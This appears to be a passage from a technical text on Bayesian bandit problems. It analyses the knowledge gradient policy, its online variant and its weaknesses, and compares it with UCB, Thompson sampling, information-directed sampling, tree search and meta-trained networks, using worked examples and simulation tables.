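| 40 | 5 | 66.1 | 60.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 64.0 | 61.5 |

The laboratory should include all forty compounds if it uses the less noisy test, but with the noisier one it does better to leave out half at random, even though the best compound then has a 50% chance of being left out. Including more compounds raises the expected score of the best one, but five noisy tests are too few to identify it. A laboratory that adapts as results come in can do better than any row of the table.

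### When one test changes several estimates

The laboratory's compounds probably share some of their chemistry. With correlated beliefs, a test of arm i moves the estimate of every related arm j by σ̃ⱼZ, where

σ̃ⱼ = Cov(μᵢ, μⱼ) / √(sᵢ² + σ²),

Cov is the covariance in the current beliefs, and Z is the same standard normal variable for all the arms. The knowledge gradient is

ν = E[ maxⱼ (mⱼ + σ̃ⱼZ) ] − maxⱼ mⱼ.

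Plotted against Z, each new estimate is a straight line with height mⱼ at Z = 0 and slope σ̃ⱼ. The highest estimate at any Z is on the top line there. To calculate ν exactly, a program sorts the lines by slope, removes those that are never on top, and finds the points c where the top line changes. It then sums (difference in slopes) × f(−|c|) over these points. With independent beliefs, all the lines except one are flat, and the calculation reduces to the earlier formula.

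When beliefs are correlated, a test can be valuable even if the tested compound has no realistic chance of being chosen. Suppose a simpler compound has an expected score of 20 with s = 10, and its true score has a correlation of 0.9 with the new compound's. It is also easier to measure, with noise of 10. Under independent beliefs, testing it would be worth almost nothing. With the correlation, σ̃ for the new compound is 90/√200 = 6.4, and the test is worth 0.16 points, more than ten direct tests of the new compound. The Gittins policy missed this kind of benefit in the example with eleven arms.

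Correlation also makes very large problems manageable. *Additional readings* describes a drug-discovery application in which chemists can attach different groups of atoms to a base molecule at several sites. With five sites and ten possible groups at each, there are 100,000 possible compounds. If the effects of the groups add up, the laboratory has to estimate only about fifty contributions, and every test provides information about thousands of untested compounds.

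In the stock-ordering problem, Wang and Powell found that the knowledge gradient learned faster with correlated beliefs than with independent ones. This makes sense, since ordering 60 units and ordering 61 must have similar results. The advantage depends on having roughly the right correlations, which they estimated from an initial set of observations. If two compounds are less alike than the laboratory believes, testing one can move the estimate of the other in the wrong direction.

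### Bayesian optimisation

The options often form a continuous range, such as the temperature of a reaction or the settings of a machine. *Bayesian optimisation* searches for the best setting when each trial takes a lot of time or money and there is no formula for the result. The usual prior is a *Gaussian process*, under which beliefs about the results at any finite set of settings are jointly normal, and results are less correlated the farther apart their settings are.

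The knowledge gradient is an *acquisition function*, a rule that scores possible trials. A popular alternative, *expected improvement*, values a trial by how far the tested setting is likely to exceed the best one found so far. The knowledge gradient counts any rise in the highest estimate, including at a setting that nobody has tried. This makes it more suitable for noisy trials but harder to compute.

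With a continuous range, a program can't compare every setting, and ν usually has many local peaks. *Additional readings* describes an approximate method by Warren Scott, Frazier and Powell. The low points of ν lie close to settings already tried, so the program uses those low points to guess where the peaks are and climbs from several starting points. This takes far more computation than expected improvement, but the extra time matters little if one trial takes a day. In another application, researchers tuned two parameters of a simulation model in about six runs, each of which took more than a day.

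The 2009 paper on correlated beliefs by Frazier and colleagues received a Test of Time award in 2025 from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. The award citation, reproduced in Powell's *The Knowledge Gradient*, describes a lively research area that is still producing new developments in machine learning. Later versions of the policy have helped plan experiments on the structure of RNA molecules and the stability of nanoemulsions. Others choose a batch of experiments to run simultaneously, or measure single road segments to find the shortest route across a network.

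Powell recommends the knowledge gradient mainly for expensive experiments, where prior knowledge matters most. He considers it an advantage that the policy generally has no parameters to tune, unlike simpler rules that add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. One exception is the number of tests to value together, which matters most when individual tests are very noisy.

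## How does the knowledge gradient change when every observation is also a payoff?

The offline policy tests the arm with the highest ν, regardless of its expected reward. A doctor who followed it would keep giving some patients inferior drugs forever. *On the Finite-Time Performance of the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2022) proves that the policy's cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In one of the paper's test problems, nine arms have a mean reward of 1 and a tenth has a mean reward of 2, all with the same noise. The offline policy ends up using all ten equally, so its regret grows by an average of 0.9 per round, even though its probability of naming the wrong arm as best falls exponentially. A good online policy's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

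Ilya Ryzhov, Warren Powell and Peter Frazier (2012) adapted the policy to the online setting in *The Knowledge Gradient Algorithm for a General Class of Online Learning Problems*.

### Deriving the online rule

Suppose the decision-maker will learn from the present observation and from nothing after it. They will then play the arm with the highest posterior mean in all R remaining rounds. Choosing arm i now has an expected total payoff of

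mᵢ + R × E[ maxⱼ m′ⱼ ] = mᵢ + R × (maxⱼ mⱼ + νᵢ).

The term R × maxⱼ mⱼ is the same for every arm, so the best choice is the arm with the highest

mᵢ + Rνᵢ.

With discounting and no last round, the later rounds have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ), and the score is

mᵢ + γνᵢ/(1 − γ).

With both a discount factor and a last round, the weight is γ(1 − γ^R)/(1 − γ). Below, H is whichever of these weights applies. Powell and Ryzhov call the online rule "a remarkably simple extension" of the offline one, and it needs no calculation beyond ν.

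The policy assumes that learning stops after the next trial, but the decision-maker actually updates the beliefs and recalculates the scores in every round. If the prior is right, the policy's expected total is still guaranteed to be at least that of the best plan that tries one arm once and then commits to one arm. The policy starts with the same trial as that plan, and in each later round it departs from the commitment only when doing so gives an expected total at least as high. The guarantee doesn't cover comparisons with plans that keep adapting, including the greedy policy, which also uses updated beliefs.

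In the last section's example, arm A has m = 1 and ν close to zero, and arm B has m = 0 and ν = 0.1996. Offline, the policy tests B. Online, choosing B gives up 1 in the present round and gains 0.1996 in each later one, so the rule picks B only if at least six later rounds remain. With discounting, it picks B if γ is above about 0.834.

The commuter can use the same rule to test routes on working days, without a friend's help. The choice then depends on how many trips follow today's. With four or fewer, the rule picks the 22-minute route. With five to eleven, it picks the 24-minute route, which takes only two minutes longer and has a ν of 0.48. From about twelve, it picks the 30-minute route. As R falls to zero, the rule becomes greedy.

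In the safe-and-risky example, the rule evaluates the risky arm as if we would try it once and then commit to one arm. It therefore prefers the risky arm only when R is at least 4, whereas the optimal policy already prefers it at R = 3.

### As the future becomes more important

As γ approaches 1, H grows without limit and differences in m matter less. For any given beliefs under which at least one ν is positive, the online rule then makes the same choice as the offline rule. Ryzhov and colleagues showed that, for normal payoffs, the online policy finds the best arm in this limit.

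A fixed γ gives no such assurance. If the policy kept returning to two arms with different true means, ν would fall to zero for both, their scores would approach those means, and the policy would stop choosing the worse one. It therefore eventually settles on a single arm. The means of the abandoned arms may still be uncertain, and one of those arms may be better. A higher γ makes settling on a worse arm less likely, because the policy abandons an arm only when its ν is very small.

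### The first experiments

Ryzhov and colleagues compared their knowledge gradient policy with an approximation to the Gittins policy on 100 problems, each with 100 arms and normal payoffs, and ran both policies 10,000 times on each problem. The knowledge gradient performed well against the approximation, but did worse at γ = 0.999. The value of a single observation is a poor guide to the value of learning when about a thousand later rounds could benefit from what is learned.

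They also tested the policy with correlated beliefs. They considered its ability to handle these one of its main advantages, since a Gittins index does not use observations of one arm to learn about another. The strongest competitor was interval estimation, which scores each arm by m + zs for a fixed number z. With a well-chosen z, it did about as well as the knowledge gradient. But its results depended heavily on z, which the knowledge gradient does not need, and a decision-maker facing a new problem would not know the best value in advance.

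These results are encouraging, but they compare heuristics only with each other, so they don't show how much less the policy earns than the optimal one. They also cover only normal payoffs, for which every uncertain arm has a positive ν.

### When one result can't change the choice

With success-or-failure payoffs, ν can be exactly zero for an arm that is well worth trying. This happens to the risky arm after one failure, so the online rule never selects it again, however many rounds remain.

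*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) describes a similar case, in which the policy never tries the uncertain arm. One arm succeeds half the time. The other has a success rate of 3/4 with probability p and 1/4 otherwise. If p is at most 1/4, a single success can't raise the second arm's mean above 1/2, so its ν is zero. The policy therefore plays the first arm in every round and learns nothing, and its expected regret over T rounds is pT/4.

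At p = 1/4, this is 62.5 successes over 1,000 rounds. A decision-maker who tried the uncertain arm twenty times and then committed to one arm would have an expected regret of about 5.3. The trials account for 3.75 of this, because the uncertain arm is worse with probability 3/4, and each trial then loses an average of 1/4 of a success. The small chance of committing to the wrong arm adds about 1.6.

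The KG(*) policy, which values several observations of an arm together, avoids this failure. But it can miss observations that are useful only when combined with observations of other arms. In another example from the same paper, one of many components is valuable and the decision-maker can try any mixture of them. Suppose there are 1,024 components. A mixture of q components pays 1/q if it contains the valuable one and nothing otherwise, and an alternative always pays 1/2.

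Trying half of the components reveals which half contains the valuable one, so ten trials are enough to find it. But after the first of these trials, 512 candidates remain and none looks better than the alternative, so the trial has a ν of zero. KG(*) also gives it no value, because repeating it would reveal nothing new. With a long enough horizon, both policies in effect test the components one at a time, which takes about 500 trials on average.

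### Choosing an arm that is worse in both respects

These failures come from exploring too little. In *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, James Edwards, Paul Fearnhead and Kevin Glazebrook found a different error. The online rule can choose an arm that offers both a lower expected payoff and less to learn than another arm.

The belief about an arm has a mean and an amount of evidence behind it, n. For a beta distribution, n = α + β. One arm *dominates* another if its mean is higher and its n is smaller. With discounting and no last round, choosing a dominated arm is always a mistake, because the Gittins policy, which is optimal in that setting, never does so.

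Suppose one drug has a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 3, and another has α = 1 and β = 4. The first drug dominates the second because it has a higher mean (0.25 versus 0.20) and a smaller n (4 versus 5).

- A failure would lower the first drug's mean to 1/5, level with the second drug's. A success would raise it further ahead. Neither result would give the doctor a reason to switch, so ν is zero.
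- A success would raise the second drug's mean to 2/6, which is 1/12 above the first drug's. This has a probability of 1/5, so ν is 1/60.

The rule picks the second drug if

0.20 + H/60 > 0.25,

which means that H must be above 3. With H = γ/(1 − γ), this is the case for any γ above 0.75, a fairly low discount factor. The Gittins index of the first drug at γ = 0.9 is 0.3796, and the second drug's index must be lower.

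If the second drug succeeds, its mean rises to 1/3 and it becomes the leader. Even a failure on the next trial would leave its mean above the first drug's 0.25, so its ν falls to zero. A success with the first drug would raise that drug's mean to 0.40, so its ν is 1/60. At γ = 0.9, the second drug scores 0.333 and the first scores 0.400. The second drug's success therefore makes the rule switch to the first. Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt proved in 1985 that an optimal policy for success-or-failure arms stays with an arm after a success, and Edwards and colleagues show that the knowledge gradient can violate this principle.

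### Why low success rates cause the problem

Under this rule, the value of observing the leading arm depends on how far its mean might fall, and the value of observing any other arm depends on how far its mean might rise. For a beta distribution with mean m and n = α + β, a success raises the mean by (1 − m)/(n + 1) and a failure lowers it by m/(n + 1). When m is below one half, the rise is larger than the fall. With α = 1 and β = 3, a success adds 0.15 and a failure subtracts only 0.05. A single failure rarely changes the choice, so the rule assigns little value to learning about the leader, even though several failures in a row could change the choice.

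This matters for advertising and direct mail, where few people respond. Suppose a company has two advertisements and expects each to get a response about once in eleven showings, with α = 1 and β = 10. At γ = 0.98, H is 49. The two are tied, so the rule can start with either. If nobody responds, the untried advertisement has the higher mean and the smaller n, but a failure would only bring it level with the other, so its ν is zero. The advertisement that has just failed has a lower mean but a positive ν, and the rule chooses it again. The rule switches only after eight failures in a row, while the greedy policy would switch after one.

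Payoffs with a long upper tail, which are usually small but occasionally very large, cause the same error. Edwards and colleagues work through the exponential distribution, where one observation can lower the estimated mean only so far but can raise it by any amount. They cite a 2016 paper in which Ding and Ryzhov found that with such payoffs the offline policy may never test the arm that looks best. The online rule eventually returns to that arm, because ν falls as the policy observes the others.

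Normal payoffs avoid this problem because the distribution of the next mean is symmetric and unbounded. A fall large enough to put the leader below its rival is therefore just as possible as an equally large rise by the rival. With two arms, the gap is the same for both, and the one with less evidence has the larger s̃ and so the higher ν. A dominating arm is therefore ahead in both parts of the score. With more arms, the dominating arm's gap is never larger than that of the arm it dominates, so the same conclusion holds.

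### Repairing the rule

The simplest fix is to exclude dominated arms and choose the remaining arm with the highest score. Edwards and colleagues call this *non-dominated KG*. An arm with the highest mean is never dominated, so at least one arm always remains.

*Positive KG* values the leader by the chance that its mean will rise by more than its gap over the runner-up. The first drug leads by 0.05, so its mean of 0.25 must rise above 0.30. A success, with probability 1/4, would take the mean to 0.40, which is 0.10 above that threshold. The drug's adjusted ν is therefore 0.025, higher than the second drug's 1/60, and the rule picks the first drug at any γ. The paper proves that positive KG never chooses a dominated arm if the difference in n is at least one.

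The third repair, *KG-index*, scores each arm separately. It uses the same comparison with a known payment λ as the Gittins index, but assumes that the decision made after one observation is final. The index is the λ at which trying the arm just breaks even:

λ − m = H × E[ max(m′ − λ, 0) ].

The left side is what the decision-maker gives up in the present round, and the right side is the expected gain later.

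For a success-or-failure arm, write m⁺ for the mean after one success, which is (α + 1)/(α + β + 1). A failure brings the mean below λ, so only a success, with probability m, leads to a gain. The equation becomes

λ − m = H × m × (m⁺ − λ),

and solving for λ gives

λ = (m + Hm × m⁺) / (1 + Hm).

The index is therefore a weighted average of the present mean and the mean after a success. For a uniform prior at γ = 0.9, m = 1/2, m⁺ = 2/3 and H = 9, so

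λ = (0.5 + 4.5 × 2/3) / 5.5 = 7/11 = 0.636.

The formula printed in the preprint has an error in its first term. As printed, the formula would give 1.045 here, which is impossible for an arm whose reward never exceeds 1.

| α, β | Mean | KG-index at γ = 0.9 | Gittins index at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.703 |
| 1, 2 | 0.333 | 0.458 | 0.500 |
| 1, 3 | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.380 |
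| 2, 2 | 0.500 | 0.582 | 0.635 |
| 2, 3 | 0.400 | 0.478 | 0.516 |

The KG-index is lower in every row because a decision-maker who must settle on an arm after one observation has fewer options. Choosing well depends on ranking the arms correctly, and the index does so in these rows. Edwards and colleagues prove that it never ranks a dominated arm above the one that dominates it.

The approximation gets worse as γ rises. The KG-index for the uniform prior stays below 2/3 however long the future is, while the Gittins index is at least 0.79 at γ = 0.99. All three repairs still account for only the next observation, so none would try the uncertain arm in the example with success rates of 3/4 or 1/4.

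An index is also much easier to use when the decision-maker plays several arms at once. The original rule has to score every possible combination. Choosing five arms out of twenty gives 15,504 combinations, each with 32 possible sets of results if every payoff is either a success or a failure. KG-index needs only twenty scores, although no index policy is certain to be optimal in this case.

### How much the errors cost

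Edwards and colleagues measured the loss in payoff relative to the Gittins policy in problems with discounting and no last round. They calculated the loss directly for two success-or-failure arms and used 160,000 simulated runs for other problems. They drew the true means from the prior, so the beliefs were right on average.

With uniform priors and two arms, the greedy policy lost only 0.64 to 1.77 percent for γ between 0.9 and 0.99. The knowledge gradient (KG) lost less, and non-dominated KG and positive KG lost less still. With ten arms, the three KG policies performed almost identically. At least one of ten arms usually has a mean above one half, and KG is then unlikely to choose a dominated arm.

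With γ = 0.98 and α = 1, raising β from 1 to 10 lowered the average success rate, and the knowledge gradient got steadily worse until the greedy policy outperformed it. This happened with both two and ten arms. Non-dominated KG avoided much of this loss, positive KG avoided more, and KG-index did well throughout. The original knowledge gradient also did badly when success rates were low on average but the priors were very uncertain.

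With exponentially distributed payoffs, both adjusted rules clearly beat the original. Positive KG did better than non-dominated KG, which shows that undervaluing the leader also causes mistakes when neither arm dominates the other. KG-index did best, slightly better than positive KG.

A decision-maker with success-or-failure payoffs thus has little reason to use the original rule. Positive KG takes almost no extra computation, and KG-index has a short formula. At high values of γ, an approximation to the Gittins index is better than either, because the main error then comes from looking only one observation ahead, which neither variant corrects.

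### How good is the rule with normal payoffs?

With normal payoffs, the knowledge gradient doesn't choose dominated arms, but it can misjudge the value of exploring an uncertain arm. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, one arm has a posterior variance of 1, and another has a posterior variance of 1/2. At γ = 0.95, the knowledge gradient chooses the less certain arm unless the other arm's posterior mean is higher by about 0.80. The Gittins policy switches at a lead of about 0.36, and KG-index at about 0.35. The knowledge gradient therefore explores too much here, mainly because it assigns almost no value to what the decision-maker could still learn about the better-known arm.

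The knowledge gradient rule can also switch arms too soon. Its bonus for uncertainty drops sharply after one observation of the less certain arm, so it may leave that arm even when the result was good enough to raise the arm's Gittins index and the Gittins policy would continue with it.

In simulations with ten arms, no heuristic was best in every case. The knowledge gradient and KG-index did well when observations were precise, since one observation then reveals most of what there is to learn. They were weakest when observations were moderately noisy. When observations are very noisy, learning takes so long that the greedy policy is again hard to beat.

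These simulations also cast doubt on the comparison by Ryzhov and colleagues. They had tested the knowledge gradient against an approximation to the Gittins index published by Stephen Chick and Noah Gans in 2009, which they regarded as the state of the art. Edwards and colleagues found that this approximation could lose more than 38 percent of the optimal payoff at γ = 0.9 when observations were precise. An older approximation by Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai was less accurate for arms with many observations, but it often did better because discounting gives the most weight to early rounds, when every arm has few observations. The first experiments are therefore evidence that the knowledge gradient can beat one approximation to the Gittins policy, but they provide little evidence of how close it comes to the policy itself.

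The original knowledge gradient does relatively better when the horizon is fixed. Its formula already includes R, so it explores less as the end approaches. A Gittins approximation needs a discount factor, which Ryzhov and colleagues tuned for a horizon of 50 rounds. Edwards and colleagues instead set γ = R/(R + 1) in each round, so that the later rounds have a total weight of R. With this choice, ten arms and moderate noise, the policies differed little for horizons of up to 400 rounds. The original knowledge gradient was slightly better than KG-index for horizons of 60 rounds or more.

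### Do correlated beliefs help online?

The offline knowledge gradient learned faster with correlated beliefs, so one might expect the same online. Edwards and colleagues found the opposite. They simulated ten arms in a row with normal payoffs, where the prior covariance between arms i and j was

exp(−λ(i − j)²).

The experiments varied λ from 0.05 to 1, so the correlation between neighbours fell from 0.95 to 0.37, and ran each policy 40,000 times at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

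The experiments compared two versions of the rule. Both used the correct correlations to update the beliefs after each observation, but only one also used them to calculate ν. The other calculated ν as if the arms were independent, and it earned more. The Gittins policy, which also ignores correlations when it chooses an arm, did better than all the heuristics even though it isn't optimal here.

Using the correlations to update beliefs still mattered, because every policy did much worse when they were left out of the updates too. Most of the benefit of correlation therefore came from learning about several arms at once, which happens whichever arm the decision-maker picks. Choosing an arm for what it would reveal about the others added nothing in these tests and made the calculation much slower.

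The researchers could not explain why the simpler version did better. They point out that if a policy explores too much, any change that makes it greedier may improve it, even if the change has nothing to do with correlation. With normal payoffs the knowledge gradient often explores too much, so its treatment of correlated arms may not have caused its worse performance.

The two papers also studied different problems. Ryzhov and colleagues used 100 arms, with a horizon of 50 undiscounted rounds in their correlated tests. A decision-maker with more arms than rounds can't try them all, so it matters a great deal which arms reveal something about the others. With ten arms, there is time to try each one, and the correlations fade as evidence builds up. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring correlations should reduce performance more when there are more arms, but their version with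 correlations was too slow to test on much bigger problems.

Their experiment isolates the effect of correlation better because it compares two versions of one rule, but it covers the conditions in which correlation should matter least. For a problem with about ten arms and many rounds, the simpler version is better. With hundreds of related arms and a short horizon, the correlated version remains a plausible choice, though tuned interval estimation did about as well even there.

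### Later uses

*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) applies the online rule to an agent that faces a new task and has a library of ready-made policies for similar ones, with each policy treated as an arm. The return from each of K trials counts toward the agent's total. In trial t, the agent can choose the policy that maximizes expected return plus (K − t)ν.

*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making for Expensive Cost Functions* (Wang, Wang and Powell, 2017) extends the knowledge gradient to problems where each outcome is a success or failure that depends on the features of the case. For example, a doctor can choose a patient's treatment but not their age or medical history. The method estimates a weight for each feature, so one patient's result changes the predictions for all later patients. The paper covers offline experiments and online decisions, but its proof that the policy is optimal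 in the limit applies only offline.

Wang and colleagues recommend the method for problems where each observation is slow or expensive, such as choosing treatments or deciding on loans. They consider other policies effective for fast-moving problems, such as learning which advertisements people click on. The original online rule did worse than the greedy policy in simulations of problems with low success rates, such as advertising.

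## What else works when the exact solution is out of reach?

The knowledge gradient replaces the full backward calculation with the value of one more observation. Other methods use a bonus for uncertainty, a random draw, an assigned value for information, simulations of future outcomes or a trained neural network.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes three success-or-failure arms with uniform priors. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in two of five. The greedy policy picks the first arm and will probably do so forever. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, so trying it again would be a waste. The third has a posterior mean of only 0.43, but there is an 18 percent chance that its true success rate is higher than the first arm's, so it is worth trying again when many rounds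 remain.

### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) is the highest average payoff that an arm could plausibly have, given the results so far. A UCB policy plays the arm with the highest bound. In a well-known version called UCB1, the bound is

average payoff + √(2 log(t) / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the decision-maker has played the arm. In the example, t is 2,005 and the three bounds are 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so UCB1 picks the third arm.

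UCB1 plays the arm with the highest bound, and every arm's true mean nearly always lies below its bound. When that holds, the chosen arm's bound is at least as high as the best arm's true mean, so the expected loss in that round is at most the gap between the chosen arm's bound and its own true mean. That gap shrinks each time the decision-maker plays the arm, so the policy can't keep choosing a much worse arm. For payoffs between 0 and 1, UCB1's regret therefore grows no faster than log(T), whatever the true means are.

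The weakness of UCB1 is that its bonus is too large. No success rate can be 2.14, and if the third arm kept succeeding 40 percent of the time, UCB1 would play it about 140 more times before returning to the first. A version called Bayes-UCB instead uses the posterior to set the bound at the value that the true mean falls below with probability 1 − 1/t. This gives a bound of 0.65 for the first arm and 0.92 for the third. Bayes-UCB also tries the third arm, but would leave it after about 40 trials in total.

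Shrinking the bonus often helps, but the right amount depends on the problem. Russo and colleagues simulated a system that recommends 100 of 1,000 items in each round. Regret was 1,223 with the full UCB1 bonus and 135 with no bonus. The best setting was a twentieth of the full bonus, with a regret of 115. With 50 items and ten recommendations, the best setting was a tenth, with a regret of 160. Thompson sampling, which needs no such setting, had a regret of 72 in the first problem and 183 in the second.

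### Choosing at random according to beliefs

*Thompson sampling* picks each arm with the current posterior probability that it is the best. The decision-maker draws one random value from each arm's posterior and plays the arm with the highest value, without having to calculate these probabilities. In the example, this picks the first arm 82 percent of the time, the third 18 percent and the second almost never.

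If payoffs lie within a range of 1 and there are K arms, the expected regret over T rounds, averaged over the prior, is at most

√(½ × K × H × T).

H is the *entropy* of the best arm's identity, which measures how unsure the decision-maker is about which arm is best. It equals −Σ p log(p), where p is each arm's probability of being best. If all K arms are equally likely to be best, H is log(K).

The proof compares what the policy loses in a round with what it learns. Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best. Its expected loss is therefore a weighted average of how much each arm's estimated payoff would rise if the decision-maker learned that the arm was the best. When these rises are large, an arm's payoffs depend heavily on whether it is the best, so observing them is informative. The square of the expected loss in any round is at most K/2 times the expected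 fall in entropy, and the total expected fall can't exceed H. In the worst case, the fall is spread evenly over the T rounds, and the losses add up to the bound.

For ten arms with uniform priors and 1,000 rounds, the bound on Thompson sampling's expected loss is 107 successes. Choosing at random would lose about 409. In simulations of this problem in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, Thompson sampling lost 28 on average, so the bound is loose, but it holds for any number of rounds. For success-or-failure arms, Thompson sampling also matches the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run.

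Thompson sampling can explore too much on short horizons because it doesn't account for the number of rounds left. *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* (2020) gives the extreme case of one remaining round, when the greedy policy is optimal. In the example, Thompson sampling would still pick the third arm 18 percent of the time, lowering the expected payoff by 0.17 each time.

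Many arms make this worse. Suppose one arm is known to succeed 90 percent of the time, and there are 1,000 untried arms with uniform priors. Thompson sampling picks the known arm only if its draws for all 1,000 untried arms are below 0.9, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Over 100 rounds it would succeed only about half the time. It might eventually find an arm better than 90 percent, but 100 rounds are too few to make up for the successes lost while searching.

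*Satisficing Thompson sampling* looks for an arm that is good enough instead of the best one. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) develops it for discounted payoffs, using the example of a recommendation system that can't predict how many times a user will return. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) also considers problems with infinitely many arms, where searching for the best arm could go on forever.

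Another remedy is to keep the random draws but adjust the distributions they come from. *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* does this by using simulations to find the settings that earn the most. This adjustment can also help with noise, which Thompson sampling doesn't directly take into account. It is equally likely to choose either of two arms with the same posterior, even if one has such noisy payoffs that another trial would reveal almost nothing.

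### Putting a price on information

UCB policies and Thompson sampling play only arms that could be the best. In the earlier example with eleven arms, playing the eleventh reveals which of the other ten gives a reward of 1 per round, but the eleventh can't be the best itself. Both methods therefore never play it and try the other ten one at a time, for an average loss of 4.5.

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proposed *information-directed sampling* to deal with such cases. In each round, it sets the probabilities of choosing each arm to minimise

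(expected regret in this round)² / (expected information gained),

where the information gained is the fall in the entropy of the best arm's identity. The eleventh arm has an expected regret of 0.945 and provides 2.30 units of information, for a ratio of 0.39. Each of the other ten has an expected regret of 0.9 but provides only 0.33 units, for a ratio of 2.49. The policy plays the eleventh arm once and the best arm from then on.

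It also tries the uncertain arm that the knowledge gradient never tried, whose success rate is either 3/4 or 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the known arm. If the higher rate has a probability of 1/4, the known arm has an expected regret of 1/16 and provides no information, while the uncertain arm has an expected regret of 3/16 and provides about 0.10 units of information. Choosing each arm with probability 1/2 gives the lowest ratio.

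The randomness matters here because without it, a rule that ignores the horizon has expected regret that grows in proportion to T for some priors. Such a rule always makes the same choice under the same beliefs, so if it ever picks the known arm, it learns nothing and picks that arm forever. If it never picks the known arm, it keeps playing the uncertain one even after hundreds of failures.

Russo and Van Roy give further examples in which looking only for the best option slows learning:

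- In the problem with 1,024 components, UCB policies and Thompson sampling test one component at a time, as the knowledge gradient does, because only a mixture with a single component can be the best. Information-directed sampling halves the number of candidates each time.
- A shop recommends ten products per visit to a customer who is one of 100 types. If it knew the type, it would fill all ten places with products for that type. Thompson sampling and UCB policies therefore test one type per visit. Information-directed sampling tests ten, and needs at most ten visits if the customer's preferences are strong.

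Some information is useless, however. If the shop can display its whole range, it always should, because the customer can then pick their favourite. Under a rule that counts any information about the customer's tastes as valuable, the shop might hide the favourite to find out which product comes second. Information-directed sampling avoids this because it counts only information about which choice is best.

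Information-directed sampling's ratio is never higher than Thompson sampling's under the same beliefs, so Thompson sampling's regret bounds also apply to it. The table shows average regret in Russo and Van Roy's simulations. The last two columns use a faster approximation to information-directed sampling, which measures information by variance.

| Policy | Ten success-or-failure arms, 1,000 rounds | Ten normal arms, 1,000 rounds | Thirty related arms, 250 rounds |
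|---|---|---|---|
| UCB with a standard bonus | 130.7 | 157.6 | 58.7 |
| UCB with a smaller bonus | 36.3 | 53.8 | 29.1 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| KG(*) | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |

The knowledge gradient and KG(*) were given the horizon, and the researchers tuned the smaller UCB bonus to the problem for the normal and related arms. Information-directed sampling did well on every problem tested without either advantage.

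With success-or-failure payoffs, the knowledge gradient was unreliable in a way the averages don't show. Its regret was below 0.7 in a tenth of the runs and above 159 in another tenth. With normally distributed payoffs, it did better than information-directed sampling at horizons of up to 750 rounds, but worse at 1,000 and 2,000.

Information-directed sampling takes much more computation than Thompson sampling. With ten success-or-failure arms, it took about 0.01 seconds per decision, while Thompson sampling took 0.00003. With 70 arms, information-directed sampling took 0.19 seconds, which could be too slow for a busy website. Neither method explores less as the last round approaches.

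### Simulating what the decision-maker will learn

Tree search looks many rounds ahead, as the backward calculation does, but it samples possible futures instead of working through all of them. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, use the following procedure before each real choice:

1. Draw one possible version of the truth from the current beliefs, such as a success rate for every arm.
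2. Simulate a series of choices and results as if that version were correct. At points that earlier simulations have reached, pick the next choice with a UCB rule. Beyond them, use a simple rule of thumb.
3. Add the total payoff to the running average for each choice along the way.

After many simulations, the decision-maker takes the first choice with the highest average.

The program never has to update beliefs within a simulation, because grouping the draws by branch of the tree has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule. For example, the risky arm has a uniform prior, so half of the simulated first trials succeed, and these come disproportionately from draws with high success rates. The average success rate among those draws is 2/3, which is the posterior mean after one success.

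In the four-round example, trying the risky arm first is better by only 0.0333. Even if every later choice in the simulations were optimal, it would take about 2,600 simulations of the risky arm for this gap to equal two standard errors. Guez and colleagues prove that the method approaches the Bayes-optimal choice as the number of simulations grows, but it does so more slowly when choices are nearly tied. In one of their tests, a known arm pays 0.5 and the other arm has a beta distribution with α = 17 and β = 19. At γ = 0.95, starting with the uncertain arm is better by only 0.0044, out of a total of about 10.

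The method is most useful where an action changes the situation as well as the beliefs, so that no index applies. In a maze with 264 possible states, it collected an average reward of 965 over 20,000 steps, compared with 671 for the best of the three competing methods that Guez and colleagues ran. The search can still go wrong for a long time if the best plan begins with choices that usually turn out badly, because the UCB rule then rarely explores that part of the tree.

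### Training a policy on many sampled problems

A neural network with memory can also learn a policy by practising. The trainer draws a problem from the prior, lets the network play it, adjusts the network to raise its total payoff, and repeats with new problems. The average payoff over many sampled problems estimates the expected payoff under the prior. A network that maximised this expected payoff would be Bayes-optimal, even if nobody had programmed it to use Bayes' rule.

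Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained ten networks on each type of two-armed problem they studied, with 20 rounds and γ = 0.95. Over 500 runs, the networks' average total payoff was virtually indistinguishable from that of the Gittins policy. The networks still played well when the problems ran for 30 rounds.

The benchmark isn't quite optimal, though. The Gittins policy is optimal when there is no last round, and at γ = 0.95 about 36 percent of the total weight falls on rewards after round 20, so it explores slightly too much for a 20-round problem. Mikulik and colleagues also measured the size of the difference but not its direction, so a network that did slightly better than the Gittins policy would count as having a gap.

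The networks' internal states contained the numbers of successes and failures for each arm, but these states could differ when the same results came in a different order. Networks that could see only the last few rounds did much worse.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), networks trained in the ordinary way approached the Bayes-optimal payoff on easier tasks. On the hardest task, where observations were unreliable, only networks that also learned to predict what they would observe came close.

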